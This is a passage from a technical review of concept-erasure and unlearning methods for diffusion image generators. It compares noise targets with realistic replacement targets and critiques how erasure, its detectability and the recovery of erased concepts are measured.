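where c_e is the concept to erase, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the same sum. The first term rules out synonyms, because their predictions are too close to those for c_e. The second favours concepts that the edit is damaging, which are usually close relatives. The two terms pull in different directions, so λ decides how close the replacement is. When they removed five object classes at once, 98.1 per cent of the pictures no longer showed the erased class, and accuracy on the other five was 73.6 per cent, compared with 78.0 for the original model. ESD reached 95.5 and 41.2 per cent.

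*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion about close relatives. It compared five types of replacement on ten concepts while keeping the removal method fixed. Unrelated replacements suppressed the concept strongly but did the most damage elsewhere. The best balance came from "siblings", which belong to the same category as the concept but lack its defining features. With one removal method, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 45.9 per cent of pictures when the replacement was an empty prompt, 35.6 per cent when it was a generic concept such as "sky", and 0.5 per cent when *SELECT*'s procedure chose a sibling. Accuracy on neighbouring concepts was 91.4, 91.6 and 92.5 per cent respectively. The procedure also trains the model to preserve other siblings, so the replacement may not be the only reason the model retained neighbouring concepts.

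A replacement close to the concept may work better because it requires a smaller change to the model. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) notes that the larger the initial gap between the predictions for the concept and for its replacement, the worse the model preserves its other abilities. If so, noise should be especially harmful. At high noise levels, SAFEMax's ideal prediction of zero is about one unit per value away from the original prediction, while the predictions for two classes differ much less because both have to recover the same added noise. Yet SAFEMax and SalUn did equally well on the retained classes of CIFAR-10. Ten distinct labels may be easier to separate than prompts that share words, so the rule could still hold for text-to-image models.

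*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, 2026) gives a geometric version of the argument. Realistic pictures occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible image codes. The paper proves two theorems about this region, but they add little to their assumptions. The first is that a poorly matched replacement almost always pushes the model out of the region. Its proof assumes that such pushes point in random directions. Stable Diffusion's codes have 16,384 values, so if the region had 100 dimensions, only 0.6 per cent of a random push's squared length would lie along it. The second theorem is that a well-matched replacement avoids this problem, but the paper defines "well-matched" as producing a push mostly along the region.

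Wen and colleagues also argue that replacing "nude" with "Mickey Mouse" gives no useful guidance and "effectively behaves as unconditional noise". Wu and colleagues' success with Pokémon is evidence against this, although it came from a different method. AutoAnchor's practical results are more persuasive than its theory. Wen and colleagues added its automatically chosen replacements to existing methods, and this improved concept removal by 6.3 per cent on average and performance on other concepts by 6.7 per cent, both measured by how well pictures matched their prompts.

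Other recent methods use simpler rules. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model choose the concept's parent category, or a clearly different concept of the same kind if there is no obvious parent. The drawback of a parent category is that it still includes the concept, as "dog" includes English springers. *TEA* (2026) trains with safe prompts that mark the boundary of the concept but never serve as its replacement. Removal still worked when the researchers made these prompts by deleting the forbidden word, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Deletion is not always enough, since "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

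*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) changes only the patches of the picture that contain the concept. During generation, it overwrites the model's internal features for those patches with features from clean patches in the same picture. It uses Gaussian noise only if the concept fills the whole picture.

### The case for noise

Replacing a removed class with noise does not make any other class more common in the output. If requests for "airplane" produce trucks instead, and users request all ten CIFAR-10 classes equally often, trucks rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the output. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edited models could be biased in what they generate, but they did not test this.

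A developer who uses noise also doesn't have to choose a substitute. The choice can imply a judgement about the subject, and Heng and Soh added a footnote saying they did not mean to suggest the two actors were clowns. They also warn that someone could use controlled replacement to erase historical events. A convincing but false picture of an event could mislead people in a way that noise could not.

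The same applies to harmless requests. Someone who doesn't know Brad Pitt's face could mistake the ordinary man for him. Static makes the refusal obvious, but it also lets an observer identify which class the developer removed.

Noise also avoids partial resemblance to the removed concept. The best realistic replacements are closely related to the concept, so they share features with it. After Wu and colleagues replaced the tench, a kind of fish, with another class, unlearning accuracy was 100 per cent, but some pictures still had tench-like features.

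### The case for a realistic picture

A realistic replacement is more useful to the user than noise, and it is closer to what a retrained model produces. When Fan and colleagues used SalUn to change a random half of the weights instead of the half it normally selects, the model produced noisy pictures for "airplane". They took this as a sign of excessive forgetting, because their retrained model did not produce noise.

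The claim that a realistic replacement disturbs the model less than noise has weaker support. Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues show that close replacements do less damage than unrelated or empty ones, but neither group tested noise. On CIFAR-10, the two targets do similar damage, so noise is a reasonable choice for a generator with a few fixed labels. For text-to-image models, noise also discards everything else in the prompt, which is reason enough to prefer a realistic replacement even if noise does no more damage to other concepts.

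## How success is measured, and what the noise reveals

Researchers usually check whether a class has been removed by running the model's images through a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Noise looks nothing like those photographs, so the score of a model that produces noise depends partly on how the classifier handles it.

### Why static counted as a bird

A CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten logits and converts them into probabilities that sum to 1, so it has to give every picture one of ten labels, even one that shows none of the ten objects. The classifier that Spartalis and colleagues used labelled static as "bird". When they removed the bird class with SAFEMax, unlearning accuracy was therefore 0 per cent, although the pictures contained no birds. Selective Amnesia scored 1.8 per cent, which would be nine pictures if the test used 500 per class, as Heng and Soh's original test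 did.

Spartalis and colleagues recognise the mistake and warn that unlearning accuracy can mislead when used alone. But the mistake also affects the nine scores that look right. With this classifier, random noise would presumably score 100 per cent on the other nine classes and zero on birds, as SAFEMax did. A perfect score for airplanes shows only that the classifier never labelled an image "airplane", and it could miss a faint airplane under static.

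The error can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over all ten classes, unlearning accuracy is 99.5 per cent for SalUn, which generates images of another class instead of noise, and 90.0 per cent for both SAFEMax and Selective Amnesia. Without birds, SalUn ranks last of the three at 99.6 per cent, behind SAFEMax at 100 per cent and Selective Amnesia at 99.8 per cent.

Poor pictures can get a high score too. Fan and colleagues found that ESD, SalUn and the retrained model all had an unlearning accuracy of 100 per cent on CIFAR-10, but they suspect that ESD scored this high partly because its pictures for the forget class were poor. Its FID on the retained classes was 17.37, compared with 11.69 for the retrained model.

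Unlearning accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the classifier is. For the SAFEMax model with birds removed, classifier entropy averaged 1.156 nats. For a picture with that entropy, the classifier gives the most likely label a probability between about 0.33 and 0.74, so it was far from certain about pictures that all counted as failures.

### Entropy scores from different papers

Classifier entropy reflects this doubt, but it measures the classifier's uncertainty about the edited model's pictures, not how varied those pictures are. Wu and colleagues nevertheless read their score of about 2.02 nats as a sign that the edited models had become uncertain.

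The score also depends on the scale of the classifier's logits. Suppose that static gives "bird" a logit 3.2 higher than the other nine labels, which are all equal. The entropy is then 1.17 nats. A second classifier whose logits are half as large would label every picture in the same way, but its entropy would be 2.07 nats. A difference like this could account for most of the spread in published scores for removing airplanes from CIFAR-10 models:

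| Experiment | Noise used in training | Training steps | Classifier | Classifier entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia, Heng and Soh | Uniform, as the clean picture | 20,000 | ResNet34 | 1.47 |
| Selective Amnesia, Spartalis and colleagues | Uniform, as the clean picture | 20,000 | ResNet34 | 1.06 |
| SAFEMax, Spartalis and colleagues | Gaussian, as the denoiser's target | 1,000 | ResNet34 | 1.13 |
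| EraseDiff, Wu and colleagues | Uniform, as the denoiser's target | About 300 | ResNet | About 2.02 |

The first two rows differ by 0.41 nats, although both laboratories used the same method, the same number of steps, and a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. That gap is almost six times the 0.07 nats by which SAFEMax beat Selective Amnesia on airplanes within one laboratory, so scores from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods.

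The comparison within one laboratory is more reliable because Spartalis and colleagues scored both methods with the same kind of classifier. SAFEMax scored higher for all ten classes, by 0.07 to 0.25 nats. But the two methods are designed to produce different kinds of static, so the result may only show which kind makes the classifier less certain.

Wu and colleagues started from Heng and Soh's trained generator but used a different noise target, number of steps and removal method. Their printed formula for entropy omits the logarithm, but they follow Heng and Soh's evaluation, so their score of 2.02 is probably in nats. If it were in bits, it would equal only 1.40 nats, slightly below Heng and Soh's score.

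### Checks that suit noise

The control suggested earlier, running the classifier on static from a random number generator, would have revealed the bird problem before any editing.

A better classifier would have an eleventh label, "none of these". Training examples for this label should include several kinds of static and pictures of unrelated things. Photographs with added noise should keep their original labels, so that a faint airplane still counts as an airplane. Researchers could then report how many pictures show the forget class, another class or nothing recognisable. SAFEMax's "birds" would probably be mostly unrecognisable, while SalUn's would mostly show another class. The classifier might still fail on a kind of static absent from its training data, so the test set should include one.

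People should inspect the pictures too. If an inspector finds no airplanes in 500 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Inspection also catches false alarms in ordinary pictures. Heng and Soh checked 16 pictures that a nudity detector had flagged in one category and found that only ten belonged there.

Statistics of the pixels need no classifier at all:

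- **The distribution of values.** A histogram would show whether the values are spread evenly, as in uniform noise, or piled up at the two extremes, as in SAFEMax's ideal static.
- **The correlation between neighbouring pixels.** In pure noise it is zero. In 500 CIFAR-10-sized pictures there are about 1.5 million horizontal pairs of values, so the correlation should stay within about 0.002 of zero by chance. If a leftover photograph supplied 1 per cent of the variance and its neighbouring pixels had a correlation of 0.9, the measured value would be about 0.009.
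- **The average picture.** Averaging 500 outputs shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 22, so a shared layout, such as a bright sky, would become visible.
- **The variation between pictures.** A model that returns the same static every time has zero output entropy, which a classifier cannot detect from single pictures.

A correlation above zero would not prove that an airplane remains, because an imperfect denoiser can produce slightly smooth static even when no airplane remains. Running a denoising program on the outputs and classifying the results would be a more direct test for a hidden object. All these checks cover only what the model draws on request. Testing whether the class can return requires training the model further.

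### What a retrained model would draw

Noise counts as a success in the tests above, but it is the wrong output if the aim is to match a retrained model. When Fan and colleagues requested an airplane from their retrained model, it produced unrelated pictures. This is plausible because the model was trained to turn noise into photographs for nine labels and was never trained to stop doing so for the tenth.

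Static therefore suggests that someone deliberately removed the class. A wrong but realistic picture is weaker evidence, because someone who requests an airplane and gets a truck can tell that the model does not draw airplanes, but not whether it ever could.

The difference is larger for names in a text-to-image model. Suppose an observer tries 1,000 names, including 199 that the model never learned and one that the developer removed. The model draws a stranger for each name it never learned. If it also draws a stranger for the removed name, each of those 200 names has a 0.5 per cent chance of being the removed one. If it produces static for the removed name, the observer knows which name the developer removed.

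### Evidence from classifiers

*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in image classifiers. They removed one class at a time from a CIFAR-10 classifier and from a face recognition model trained on ten celebrities, then compared the results with models retrained without that class. A retrained classifier has to give a picture from the removed class one of the remaining labels, and it tends to choose a similar class with low confidence.

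One baseline trains the classifier on the forgotten pictures with random labels, which is the nearest equivalent of a noise target. If each picture gets a new random wrong label each time it is used in training, the best prediction gives each of the nine other classes a probability of one ninth, with an entropy of 2.20 nats. A retrained model might give an airplane picture probabilities of 0.6 for "bird", 0.3 for "ship" and 0.1 for "truck", with an entropy of 0.90 nats.

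Chen and colleagues found that entropy on the forgotten pictures rose in the retrained model, but was much higher after training with random labels. They warn that this difference makes the forgotten pictures more conspicuous to an attacker, and call it a Streisand effect, after cases in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a picture was in the training data. A success rate far above the retrained model's suggests that the edited model still retains information about the forgotten pictures. A rate far below it is also a problem, because it suggests that the model responds to these pictures differently from pictures it has never seen. Random labels gave a relatively low rate on CIFAR-10 but a high rate on faces, which Chen and colleagues attribute to incomplete removal, so random labels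 can fail in different ways.

Their own methods are designed to imitate the retrained model. Boundary Shrink alters each forgotten picture in a single, fairly large step that raises the original classifier's error. It then trains the model to give the unaltered picture the label that the original classifier gives the altered one. Boundary Expanding trains the model to put the forgotten pictures in an extra class, then deletes that class. Both came closer to the retrained model's entropy distribution and attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, the model produced by Boundary Shrink still recognised 5.9 per cent of the forgotten training pictures, compared with 10.4 per cent for random labels and zero for the retrained model.

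These experiments support the argument about noise only by analogy. Noise from a generator should be even easier to notice than a classifier's high entropy, because it appears in the picture itself rather than in the output probabilities.

### Evidence from generators

Newer evidence comes from *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), in which Chen, Pal and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One of their two removal methods, RMU, trains a model so that its internal activations on the unwanted text move towards a fixed random vector. The vector resembles a noise target, but it is the same for every text.

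After RMU, the largest model often gave incoherent answers about the removed topics. The researchers measured the perplexity of its answers, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the text. On 3,000 questions about the removed topics, the edited model's perplexities clearly differed from the original's. On 3,000 general questions, the researchers could not distinguish the two models' perplexities.

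They then trained small classifiers to recognise edited models. In some tests, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent even on questions unrelated to the removed topics. For RMU, classifiers that used the model's final internal activations did much better than those that used only its text. Training a classifier requires labelled outputs from both the original and the edited model, so an ordinary user could not easily repeat this. However, a user can notice gibberish about a removed topic without a classifier.

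Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, showed that people with both the original and the edited weights of an image or video generator can often identify undisclosed removed concepts, even if the edited model produces realistic pictures in their place. The choice between noise and a realistic picture therefore matters most when users can request pictures but cannot download the model.

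### When the sign of removal matters

What the noise reveals matters most when a person asks a developer to delete their data. *Boundary Unlearning* gives the example of face recognition, where forgetting one person means removing a whole class, and cites the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. If a model produces static for that person's name, anyone who prompts it with the name learns that the developer singled it out. In a model trained on a clinic's patients, this could reveal that the person was a patient. The original model may be public and still able to draw the person, but, as Deng and colleagues point out, it does not reveal whom the developer chose to protect.

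When the removed concept is a person, the edited model's output for that person's name should look like its output for names it never learned. A stranger's face would usually meet this standard better than noise. A developer could also train the model to produce noise for many unknown names, so that noise no longer singled out one person, but users would then lose the ordinary pictures they get for those names.

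Noise in the output shows that something was removed, but this matters much less when a developer blocks a class it has publicly listed as harmful. If the usage policy already says that the model will not draw sexual images, the noise reveals nothing new about the developer's decision. It also gives an auditor a simple result to check. The developer is not trying to match a retrained model here, so differing from one is not a failure.

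When a harmful class is not on any public list, noise in the output could help someone find out that the developer considered it dangerous and focus on recovering it. A developer who wants to keep the list of removed classes confidential has the same reason to avoid noise as one protecting a private individual.

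## Whether the removed class can return

A generator that answers "airplane" with static no longer shows airplanes on request, but it may still have everything it needs to draw one. Mandal and Gottwald call the first result behavioural suppression and define it as

P(sim(x, D_f) ≥ s) ≤ r

where x is a picture from the edited model, D_f is the forget-class data and sim measures similarity. The model passes if no more than a share r of its pictures resemble the forget class by s or more. The weights do not appear in the definition.

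A program that returned random pixels for the label "airplane" and ran the original generator for every other label would pass a test of forgetting, even though it kept all the original weights. A network trained on a noise target can learn the same rule, because the loss for the forget class covers only the outputs for that label. The training is therefore meant only to suppress the class, and any loss of the underlying ability to generate it is a side effect. Li and colleagues' completion models keep that ability by design, since their decoder is unchanged. A token model with nearly maximum entropy can also still rank the forbidden token first.

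### The noise belongs to a condition

Selective Amnesia, SAFEMax and the noise version of EraseDiff all train the model to produce noise when it is given the forget label. EraseDiff's forget loss, for example, averages only over forget-class images paired with their own label. If the edit leaves the denoiser's unconditional prediction unchanged, a CIFAR-10 model edited to forget airplanes still generates them in about one in ten images when sampled without a class label.

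Ordinary training on the retained classes could lower this number. If the developer keeps blanking 10 per cent of the labels, the unconditional prediction learns from only the nine remaining classes and should gradually stop producing airplanes. But it would get little training, equivalent to 100 full iterations out of SAFEMax's 1,000 and 2,000 out of Selective Amnesia's 20,000. At the same rate, it got the equivalent of 80,000 steps out of the 800,000 in the original training of Heng and Soh's model.

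The developer should not blank the labels of the noise pictures, because the unconditional prediction would then learn static too, and guidance uses that prediction for every retained class.

The forgetting scores for these three methods come from pictures generated with the forget label, so they do not measure how often airplanes appear without it. Counting airplanes in 500 unconditional pictures before and after the edit would be enough to measure this. A count of 50 typically varies by about seven by chance, so a fall to 30 would be clear.

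Two other methods deal with the unconditional prediction directly, and neither uses a noise target. Panda and colleagues removed classes from unconditional diffusion models, which have no label to attach noise to, so the edit has to make the class rarer in everything the model generates. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ACE, a text-to-image method that constrains both the conditional and unconditional predictions to stop an erased concept from returning when someone edits an existing picture.

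### Synonyms and descriptions

A text-to-image model can generate an airplane from "jet", "Boeing 747" or a description of something taking off from a runway. Noise training changes the output for these prompts only if the network processes them similarly to the prompts used in that training.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that even a prompt the model doesn't understand, such as a random string of letters, tends to produce a coherent picture rather than static. A description that the noise training missed should therefore also produce an ordinary picture, possibly of an airplane.

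Removal methods are often trained on only a few prompts. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues generated about 400 pictures from the same four words that Heng and Soh had used for Selective Amnesia, which had missed many indirect prompts. For the tests in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), the researchers gave SAFREE, which filters the encoded prompt, 12 terms for each concept, including synonyms, sub-breeds and whole phrases, so they evidently did not expect one word to cover the others.

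Suppression can reach synonyms, though. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) used EraseDiff to remove automobiles, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion, then tested the objects' names and synonyms. The edited model scored 0.002 on a scale where 1 means it always drew the object. None of these text-to-image experiments is known to have replaced the concept with noise, so how far the noise would spread to synonyms, or to neighbouring concepts such as gliders, has not been measured.

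### Why a relearning test needs a retrained model

Quick relearning suggests leftover knowledge only if the edited model learns to draw airplanes faster than a model that never saw one, since any working generator can learn to draw them from enough photographs. The model retrained without airplanes is the right comparison because it learned the same nine other classes and has the same general skill with skies, edges and metal surfaces.

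Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) make this argument for image classifiers in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. Their score counts recovery of the forget class only to the extent that the model stays accurate on the retained classes, and they subtract the score of a matched retrained model. The class was recoverable after several removal methods, but only some of these methods scored higher than the retrained model. The study included no generators, so it did not test the kind of noise target discussed here.

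Mandal and Gottwald ran a relearning test on the VAEs they had edited. They trained each model on 20 forget-class pictures for 50 updates and measured how much the share of that class rose among 128 generated pictures. They then divided this rise by the rise in a model retrained without that class, so a value above 1 means that the share rose more in the edited model.

| Method | Digit 1 (MNIST) | Male faces (CelebA) |
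|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 0.000 | Not reported |
| Reversed and ordinary steps in turn | 0.315 | Not reported |
| Earlier feature-removal method | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Retrained model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratios correspond to whole numbers of pictures if the retrained model gained 111 pictures of the digit and 70 of male faces. In that case, UNO, which pushes the gradients of the two losses towards right angles, would have gained 30 pictures of the digit and 95 of male faces. Both differences are larger than the sampling error of a few pictures, but each value comes from a single run, and a different set of 20 examples might have changed it.

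Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the MNIST models had truly forgotten the digit and that the CelebA models still encoded male faces. The MNIST conclusion is less certain than the CelebA one. A model that had only forgotten the digit should relearn it about as fast as the retrained model, not at a quarter of the speed, so the edit may have left the weights in a state from which the digit is hard to learn. Reversed training is the extreme case, with a perfect score of 0.000 but a wrecked model.

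None of these methods used a noise target, so no one has measured how well noise-trained models resist relearning. The class might return more slowly because the model would first have to stop drawing static for "airplane". After that, any airplane knowledge left in the unconditional prediction might speed up relearning. A test that stopped after 50 updates could detect the delay but miss the later speed-up.

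Mandal and Gottwald also found ESD particularly resistant on ImageNet. They lacked the resources to retrain the ImageNet model from scratch, so there is no retrained model against which to judge the resistance.

### Ordinary training on unrelated pictures

A removed class can return without anyone trying to bring it back. Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the edited models for 1,000 steps on images of other subjects. For the three erased objects, these images showed subjects such as trout, bees and roses. For the 100 erased celebrities, they showed ten other celebrities. The table shows how often the model produced the removed concept for five of the methods. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention weights so that the concept maps to something more general.

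| Method | Objects, before | Objects, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.192 | 0.990 | 0.144 | 0.950 |
| EraseDiff | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| SalUn | 0.831 | 0.913 | 0.363 | 0.939 |
| MACE | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.391 |
| UCE | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

This test does not require a retrained model. Pictures of trout and roses cannot teach a model to draw ships, so if ships return after training on those pictures, they must come from knowledge that the edit left behind. In a smaller version of MACE's celebrity erasure, with ten names erased, 20 training steps were enough to bring some of the celebrities back.

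EraseDiff's collapse is not clear evidence about noise targets, because Wu and colleagues used one only on CIFAR-10. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention noise only in a footnote explaining why a successful removal must leave the model able to draw other things. Otherwise, a model that produced only noise would pass every test.

They also offer a theory based on a linear denoiser that predicts the noise as W·x_t. In this model, a concept is a set of directions in image space, and successful removal makes W predict zero along them. Zero is also SAFEMax's ideal prediction for the forget label. Further training on any pictures then pushes W away from zero along each of these directions, with a gradient of 2√(1−ᾱ_t), because every direction of a noisy picture contains noise and predicting it lowers the loss.

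This shows that the model relearns to denoise, but not that it regains the concept. Once a linear denoiser fits the new pictures, it generates only as much variation along the concept's directions as those pictures contain, so the theory cannot explain how training on trout pictures restores ships. The general bound does not help either, because it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of P_S·P_C·P_S, where P_S and P_C project onto the directions of the new training gradients and of the concept. That eigenvalue is zero unless both sets of directions span the whole space. For a noise-trained model, the theory suggests at most that later training without the noise term could weaken the static.

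### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways a removal might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept by any method. They tested seven removal methods on ten objects and three artistic styles.

In one test, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps and the edited model finished the picture. Another test added extra noise after every step and, from several attempts, kept the picture closest to the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

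| Method | Ordinary prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed training | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
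| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

All seven methods appear to remove the concept when tested with an ordinary prompt. But when given part of a picture to complete, the model edited with UCE still draws the concept 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the original model. Specially optimised inputs also bring the concept back far more often for UCE and ESD-x than for reversed training or STEREO.

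The methods that best resisted the concept's return also did the most damage elsewhere. After reversed training, the classifier recognised only about half of the unrelated pictures, so some of the concept's apparent destruction may be general damage to the model. A retrained model would have helped to separate the two, but Lu and colleagues had none. Their test of filling in a masked part of a picture is less informative, because the classifier also saw the part that was never masked. In that test, it recognised the concept 61.7 per cent of the time even after reversed training.

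They tested no noise-target method, so it is unknown where one would fall in this scheme. A noise target tied to a label looks like avoidance, and SAFEMax's result on the finishing test might depend on the label. Under the label "airplane", its denoiser has learned to predict zero for partly noised airplane photographs, so it should leave the picture unfinished. It has had no such training with a blank label, so it could well complete the airplane in that case.

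### Auditing the internal features

In the most recent evaluation, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internal activations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express those activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They compared the original and edited models on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, to find the cat features that had weakened. They then strengthened those features in the edited model and checked whether cats reappeared in new scenes. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

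The audit covered 13 concepts and six removal methods, though not every combination. Cats edited out with UCE reappeared in 76 per cent of tests, compared with none for random features. Bicycles came back in every test for four of the five other audited combinations, and nudity in 48 to 77 per cent of tests. Monet's style never returned, and most of the other styles and copyrighted characters seldom did.

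Averaged over the four objects, the rate was 85 per cent for ESD-x, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and 52 per cent for ESD-u, which is not limited to them. This fits the idea that a narrow edit breaks the link between the prompt and the object but leaves most of the model's ability to draw the object intact. The rates somewhat overstate how well the audit performs, since each is the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene.

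The strengthened features take their values from the original model, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so the audit supplies some of the information it is meant to detect. Testing random features does not fully control for this, because a model never trained on cats might also generate something cat-like if given the original model's cat features. Ruling that out would require testing a model retrained without cats. Some recovered pictures showed only the texture or parts of the concept. A failure to recover the concept is equally limited evidence, because it applies only to the features and strengths tried.

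None of the six methods is identified as using a noise target, so the audit provides no measurement of one.

### Different starting noise

An edit can work for one starting noise and fail for another. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts for nudity, first with one fixed starting noise per prompt and then with 20 random ones. For the prompts that passed the first test, they also calculated how often nudity appeared in the other pictures from those prompts, a rate they call re-emergence. The last column shows the effect of their remedy.

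| Method | Nudity, one start (%) | Nudity, 20 starts (%) | Re-emergence (%) | Re-emergence with remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 | Not applied |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 | Not applied |
| EAP | 32.5 | 28.6 | 25 | 10 |
| RECELER | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 | 6 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 | 2 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 | 0.5 |

The headline figure of "up to 55%" comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly suppressed nudity. For the four methods that received the remedy, the original rates were 4 to 25 per cent. The overall rate also barely changes whether each prompt gets one start or 20, so fresh noise does not make the edited models worse. But it does show that one picture is a poor test of a prompt. If every prompt that ESD passed had the same 7 per cent chance of failing, 77 per cent of them would fail at least once in 20 attempts.

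The remedy, adaptive noise sampling, concentrates training on the starting noises where removal still fails. At each step it generates pictures from 20 starting noises, uses a classifier to score how strongly each picture shows the concept, and trains on the four highest-scoring. Over all 4,000 pictures, failures fell from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 491 to 60 for ACE. FID improved slightly for ESD and RECELER and worsened slightly for ACE and EAP.

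The study included no noise-target method, so how much such methods depend on the starting noise is also unmeasured. In theory, a model trained perfectly towards a noise target would produce static from every starting noise. The remedy could backfire with a noise target if the classifier mistakes static for the forget class, as the CIFAR-10 classifier mistook it for birds. The remedy would then keep choosing starting noises that already produce static.

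### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough if users cannot alter the weights. A developer who runs the generator on a private server and offers a fixed list of labels can stop users from leaving the label blank, changing the guidance, training the model or accessing its activations, so the hidden ability to draw airplanes does little harm.

A developer who controls the list of classes users can request could also remove "airplane" from it, without affecting the retained classes. Noise training is more useful when a filter might fail to recognise a request, though its value then depends on how well the noise generalises to synonyms. It also has an advantage when the developer publishes the weights, because users could switch off a filter. But those users can also train the model further and may restore the class, so suppression is least secure in this case.

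Some risk remains even if the model stays on a private server. If an inspection of 500 pictures finds no airplanes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 airplanes in a million requests. The developer's own later training could also bring the class back, so the developer needs to repeat the tests after each update.

Each defence tried so far solves only part of the problem. UCE hardly changed under further training but did badly in the finishing test and the feature audit, so success against one route is weak evidence of success against the others. Steering is applied during generation, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. It is also hard to tune. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that weak steering fails to neutralise the concept, while strong steering suppresses harmless features and spoils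 the picture.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue for judging a model by how easily it relearns as well as by its current behaviour, and for formal guarantees. Certified unlearning, which for neural networks usually means training on the retained data with added randomness, requires that for every set S of possible weights

P(edited ∈ S) ≤ e^a · P(retrained ∈ S) + b

and the same with the two models exchanged, where a and b are small. A noise target cannot meet this requirement. Let S be all the weights that produce static for "airplane". The edited model is almost certain to be in S and the retrained model almost certain not to be, so b would have to be close to 1, and the guarantee would then be empty.

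A developer could still combine the two by certifying the removal first and doing the noise training afterwards. Selective Amnesia's noise training needs only the label, random pixels and the model's own pictures of the retained classes, so it would not reintroduce any airplane data. The guarantee would then hold relative to a retrained model given the same noise training.
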